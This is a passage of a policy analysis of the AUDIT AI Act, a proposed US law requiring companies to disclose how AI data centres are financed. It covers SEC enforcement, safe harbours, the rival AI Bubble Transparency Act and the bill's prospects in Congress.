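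Woodcock, like Atkins, favours policing what companies disclose under the current rules. EconoTimes also describes guidance that SEC staff issued in June 2024. The guidance created no new duties, but under it staff check whether a company has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects and whether it describes its own risks.

This approach works better against exaggerated claims than against failures to disclose, because under the *Macquarie* ruling the main anti-fraud rule mostly does not cover silence. If a company never mentioned a guarantee, the SEC could argue that other existing rules required disclosure, but it would first have to show that the guarantee was material.

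### Who could enforce the new rules

If a company had to list every AI guarantee above $1 billion and left out one for $6 billion, the SEC could charge it with filing an incomplete report. The SEC wouldn't have to prove that the guarantee was material or that anyone meant to deceive investors. It could seek a fine and order the company to correct the filing, though the publicity might matter more than the fine to a very large company.

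Investors would have a harder time enforcing the rules, since the law on periodic reports does not let shareholders sue simply because a company left out a required item. Those who bought shares on a stock exchange would generally have to show that the omission made another statement misleading, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result.

People who bought in a registered offering would be much better placed to sue, because they can sue over the omission of a material fact that the company was "required" to include in its registration statement, even if it said nothing misleading about the subject. Only the SEC could act if the court considered the omission immaterial.

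The SEC could lower companies' legal risk by letting them "furnish" the information instead of filing it. Furnished information does not automatically become part of a registration statement, and one of the laws on false filings does not apply to it. The SEC made this choice in its 2020 rule on payments to governments. Companies would then write more freely but have less reason to check their figures.

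Some companies may try to keep investors' claims out of court. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer treat a company's mandatory arbitration clause as a reason to delay its share offering. Such clauses send disputes to private arbitrators and can stop shareholders from suing as a group. Peirce supports the change because even baseless lawsuits are expensive. The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins and Public Company Disclosure Reform* (2025) notes that Atkins also used his stock exchange speech to call for changes to shareholder lawsuits. If arbitration became common, enforcement of the new rules would depend more on the SEC.

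### Protection for forecasts

A 1995 law shields a company from many private lawsuits over a forecast if the forecast carries meaningful warnings or if investors cannot prove that the company knew it was false. This safe harbour does not stop the SEC from bringing a case.

The safe harbour would protect only some of the disclosures that the AUDIT AI Act requires. It would cover forecasts, such as a company's estimate of what a campus will be worth in 2033, but not existing facts, such as the company's guarantee of $28 billion of the campus's value or the rent in a signed lease. It also excludes initial public offerings and financial statements prepared under accounting standards. Companies would therefore have a reason to put forecasts in management's discussion, where the forecasts would have more protection than in the notes to the accounts.

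Neither Faisal nor IANS mentions a new safe harbour in the bill. The SEC could add one, as it did in the climate rule for companies' emissions targets and plans. Facts about existing contracts don't need a safe harbour, but one would be sensible for estimates of how rising computing costs would affect profit, since companies might otherwise give vague answers.

### Company judgement or fixed items

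Atkins argues that companies should judge what is material because nobody can predict what investors will need to know. A rule written for today's data-centre leases may miss whatever replaces them, while a general duty to report material risks covers new kinds of deal. Fixed rules also go out of date. In 1982 the SEC set a $100,000 threshold for reporting certain environmental penalties and did not raise it until 2020, by which time inflation had cut its value by more than half.

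Peirce adds that detailed mandates lead companies to "fill in the blanks" of the SEC's script. Investors can get many pages that tell them little, and small companies pay a larger share of their income to produce them. She also doubts that the SEC should try to define a technology that is changing quickly.

The case for fixed items is strongest where companies' own judgements hide information from everyone else. If a company mentions no guarantees, an investor cannot tell whether it has none or has decided they are too small to matter. With a fixed threshold, a company that mentions none has no guarantees above that amount. The disclosures are also easier to check, because the SEC does not have to argue about what a reasonable investor would think.

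The SEC has long required companies to report transactions with their own directors and executives above a set amount, currently $120,000 for most companies. That sum would be trivial to Meta or Nvidia, but investors still want to know if a director's family is selling to the company. One could therefore dispute Peirce's claim that the SEC can't require companies to disclose immaterial information without an order from Congress, though the Act could settle the matter for AI.

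A fixed threshold suits names, amounts, dates and guarantee terms, because companies already have these facts and the threshold would make them comparable at fairly low cost. A materiality test makes more sense for a company's account of how AI might harm its business, which depends much more on its circumstances. The SEC could write the rules this way if Congress left it enough discretion, but a Commission that dislikes fixed disclosure items would be unlikely to do so unless the Act required them.

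## The bill's supporters, its rivals and its path through Congress

The SEC's current leaders would probably write fixed disclosure rules only if Congress clearly ordered them to, and such an order would need votes from both parties. The AUDIT AI Act starts with the support of two senators from each party.

### The sponsors' reasons

Warner has explained his reasons in the most detail. He said that investors and policymakers "deserve to know where that money is going", and IANS reports that he is mainly worried about companies financing their own customers and borrowing through entities outside their own accounts. Faisal adds that Warner called the web of AI funding a potential systemic risk and wants more scrutiny of the companies at the centre of the boom, including Nvidia.

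The bill came out during a sell-off in which the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, lost 10% in a week. Two weeks later Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. According to Raw Story's *'Dramatic' economic meltdown in view after disastrous Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Warner then warned about the whole economy because Huang seemed to understand so little. Warner also has local reasons for his interest in AI. Virginia is at the heart of the debate over data centres, and he made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, as Curi reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (2026).

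Neither IANS nor Faisal quotes Alsobrooks or the two Republicans on the bill, so their motives are less clear. Kennedy has worked with Warner on AI in financial markets since 2023. "AI is moving quickly, and our laws should do the same," he said of their Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, in the Minden Press-Herald's *Kennedy, Warner introduce bill to protect American investments from AI manipulation*. He was talking about market manipulation, which has little to do with data-centre debt. He has no obvious local reason to make data-centre financing look suspect, since his state, Louisiana, offers data centres tax breaks and is home to Meta's Hyperion campus.

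Rounds chairs the Banking subcommittee that oversees the SEC, and Warner is its senior Democrat. In his *Opening statement* (Rounds, 2025) at a July 2025 hearing on AI in capital and insurance markets, Rounds praised Warner as a leader on AI policy. He also criticised a rule that the SEC had proposed in 2023 under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler. That rule would have made brokers and advisers eliminate certain conflicts of interest in the software they use to guide customers. Opposing it is consistent with supporting the AUDIT AI Act, which would require companies to report their financing but not restrict how they arrange it. The two senators have also proposed an Economy of the Future Commission, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) lists among his earlier bills on AI and the economy.

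An older bill may be a better guide to the Republicans' thinking. In 2019 Warner, Kennedy and Rounds were among eight senators who introduced the ILLICIT CASH Act, which would have made companies tell the Treasury who really owned them. It was aimed at criminals who hide behind shell companies, whereas the SPVs that own data centres are legal and usually have well-known investors. Still, Kennedy and Rounds were willing to make companies report information when they thought a legal structure hid it from the authorities.

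### Endorsements and likely opponents

IANS names two supporters from outside Congress, who both gave statements for the sponsors' press release. Robert Jackson, a law professor, held a Democratic seat on the SEC from 2018 to 2020. In the statement Faisal quotes, he said ordinary investors deserve to know who is behind the changes AI will bring and "how they're paying for it". Jackson has long wanted companies to disclose more, and in 2011 he helped write a petition asking the SEC to make them report their political spending.

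Paul Munter's endorsement may carry more weight with accountants. Until January 2025 he was the SEC's chief accountant, its main adviser on financial reporting and its link to the FASB. He had also been a partner at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, so he knows how much work new disclosures create. IANS does not report which parts of the bill he praised. His support would matter most for the accounting study, because his old office would probably carry it out. Neither man can influence how the present commissioners would write the rules.

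IANS and Faisal report no response from business groups, technology companies, large investors or the Trump administration. Business groups would probably object to at least some of the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, joined the lawsuits against the SEC's rules on conflict minerals, payments to governments and share buybacks. Large technology companies might oppose the financing provision less strongly if they already publish most of the figures. They have more reason to resist naming landlords and lenders or publishing their AI policies.

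The closest thing to an official position is Atkins and Peirce's resistance to a different proposal, the AI disclosures that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025. Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* describes that proposal as pushing the SEC into a role that the White House would also prefer to avoid. In September 2025, Donald Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, while the AUDIT AI Act would add to their quarterly reports.

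### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act on 11 June 2026, five months before the AUDIT AI Act. Their bill addresses the same debt from the lenders' side. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) would collect data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on the shares and debt they hold in AI companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The bill's definition of AI companies includes chipmakers, data centres, cloud providers and model developers.

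The OFR would give its data to Congress. The Financial Stability Oversight Council would then publish a report on how exposed financial companies are and how an AI shock could spread. It would also recommend ways to reduce the danger.

A hypothetical bond sale shows how the two bills differ. Suppose a listed technology company owns 20% of an SPV, rents the SPV's data centre and guarantees $9 billion of the building's value. The SPV sells $8 billion of bonds privately. An American life insurer buys $500 million of them, a foreign pension fund buys $300 million, and a private credit fund buys $200 million, half of it with money borrowed from a bank.

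| Fact about the bond | Under the AUDIT AI Act | Under the AI Bubble Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| The SPV's link to its tenant | Public, in the tenant's annual and quarterly reports | The OFR might see only the SPV's name |
| The $8 billion total | Public, if the SEC required debt levels | The OFR would see the part that American financial companies hold |
| The $9 billion guarantee | Public, though the notes to the accounts may already cover it | Probably not collected |
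| The insurer's $500 million | Not disclosed | Known to the OFR and Congress |
| The credit fund's $200 million | Not disclosed | Known to the OFR and Congress |
| The bank's $100 million loan to the fund | Not disclosed | Known only if the OFR counted loans to such funds |
| The pension fund's $300 million | Not disclosed | Probably not collected |
| What the building would sell for without its tenant | Not disclosed | Not collected |

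American insurers already list the bonds they own in yearly statements to state regulators, and mutual funds publish their holdings too. A patient researcher could therefore find the insurer's $500 million today. The bill would add the most new information about banks and private credit funds, which do not publish such lists.

The data would be more useful if both bills passed, because Warren's covers who holds the bonds and Warner's covers whose rent repays them. If the insurer owned $500 million of bonds from each of five SPVs in different states, the OFR's data alone might show five borrowers and a well-spread portfolio. If the same technology company rented all five buildings, the OFR would also need company filings to see that $2.5 billion depended on one tenant.

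Even together, they would leave gaps. If the tenant was a private company and no listed company had guaranteed the building, the OFR would see the American lenders but might be unable to identify the tenant. The public wouldn't learn how much any particular lender held, because the council's report would describe the findings as a whole. The measures would therefore help Congress and regulators much more than a shareholder deciding whether to sell an insurer's stock.

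Supporters of Warren's bill care mainly about financial crises. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, argues that private funds hide their AI lending from the public and regulators. The law professor Hilary Allen compares the danger to that of 1929 and 2008, when financial institutions had borrowed too heavily to buy shares and debt. Both arguments make a more direct case for collecting data from lenders than for placing new duties on the companies that build data centres.

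The OFR could begin much of this work without a new law, since it already has the power to demand data from financial companies. In January 2026 Warren and other Democrats urged the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to use that power and open a formal inquiry into AI debt. The Treasury did not confirm that it would, so the bill would require the OFR to collect the data. But Bessent chairs the council that would write the public report, so he could still influence how strong its conclusions are.

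The Republicans' view of the OFR is another obstacle. In June 2025, Republicans on the Banking Committee tried to cut the office's funding through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the measure did not belong in it. Warren's bill would give the office more work, and both of the bill's sponsors are Democrats.

In September 2026, senators put forward a third proposal, which would require certain AI companies to make disclosures (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, would enforce the requirement. The proposal concerns AI systems rather than the money behind them, which is the subject of the bills from Warner and Warren.

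### The lame-duck session

The sponsors introduced the AUDIT AI Act during the lame-duck session that follows an election, 45 days before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In that time the Senate Banking Committee would normally have to approve the bill, the Senate and the House would have to pass the same text, and Trump would have to sign it.

The committee has had other business in December. Its hearing on the 3rd was about export controls and the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China, as Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows. It has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

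Faisal reports that Warner is prioritizing bipartisan AI safety legislation for the lame-duck session and hopes to advance the AUDIT AI Act soon afterwards. Faisal does not name the safety bill. In July, Warner proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the government to test the most advanced models. Putting safety legislation first makes sense if Warner thinks a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, but it leaves almost no time for the AUDIT AI Act this year.

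The sponsors could save time by attaching the bill to a larger one that Congress feels it must pass. Supporters of the ILLICIT CASH Act did this with the annual defence bill. The act's rules on company ownership became law on 1 January 2021, two days before that Congress ended, after both chambers overrode Trump's veto. But its Senate sponsors had introduced it 15 months earlier, and the House had already passed a similar bill. The AUDIT AI Act has had only a few weeks, and neither IANS nor Faisal mentions a companion bill in the House, so it will very probably lapse in January.

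In March 2025, however, Trump's Treasury exempted all American companies from the ownership law, so only some foreign companies still have to report. To survive an unfriendly administration, the AUDIT AI Act would have to limit the SEC's power to grant exemptions.

### The next Congress

A new version of the bill would go to a committee with a different chair, and the chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs it now, led an attempt in 2024 to overturn the SEC's climate disclosure rule. Democrats will hold the Senate majority from January, and Warren is set to take over, as Curi reported in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (2026).

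Warren shares Warner's concern about how companies pay for AI. In May she asked the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, how it was responding to off-balance-sheet deals that fund AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) quotes her telling the December hearing that she would fight to rein in AI development in the coming Congress.

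She could hold votes on the two bills separately or combine them. Combining them would let Congress give the SEC and the OFR the same definitions, so that regulators could match the borrowers' reports with the lenders'. But the AUDIT AI Act might then lose its Republican support, given how the party has treated the OFR. The safer course would be to pass Warner's bill first and have both agencies agree on definitions later, although regulators would then wait longer for the lenders' half of the data.

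Republican votes will matter even with a Democratic majority, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. With 51 seats, for example, the Democrats would need nine Republicans. If Kennedy and Rounds kept supporting the bill, the Democrats would still need seven more.

The Huang hearing offers some hope of that. Politico called it an "extraordinary display of bipartisan hostility" towards a powerful chief executive, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren’s Nvidia Moment Rattles Washington* (2026). Republicans including Katie Britt of Alabama and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska challenged his judgement or credibility. But the hearing was about China, and senators who want to stop chip smuggling may not care who guarantees a data centre in Ohio. Dayen (2026), in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, had urged Democrats to use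 the hearing to examine how Nvidia finances its customers. Warner could use that subject to turn anger at Nvidia into support for his bill, if he can persuade Republicans that the two problems are connected.

The House would also have to pass the bill, most likely after its Financial Services Committee considered it. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has publicly supported Huang, who says the president called him twice while he was away from Nvidia. That support may reflect Trump's view of Nvidia more than his view of disclosure, but a bill that its lead sponsor presents as a check on Nvidia could have a harder time at the White House than one about investors' rights.

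Events outside Congress could quickly change the bill's chances of passing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was making slow progress in June 2002, when the Senate Banking Committee approved its version by 17 votes to four. A week later the telecom company WorldCom admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of expenses, and within three weeks the full Senate passed the bill 97–0. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 hurt investors but gave Congress much less reason to hurry than an accounting scandal would.
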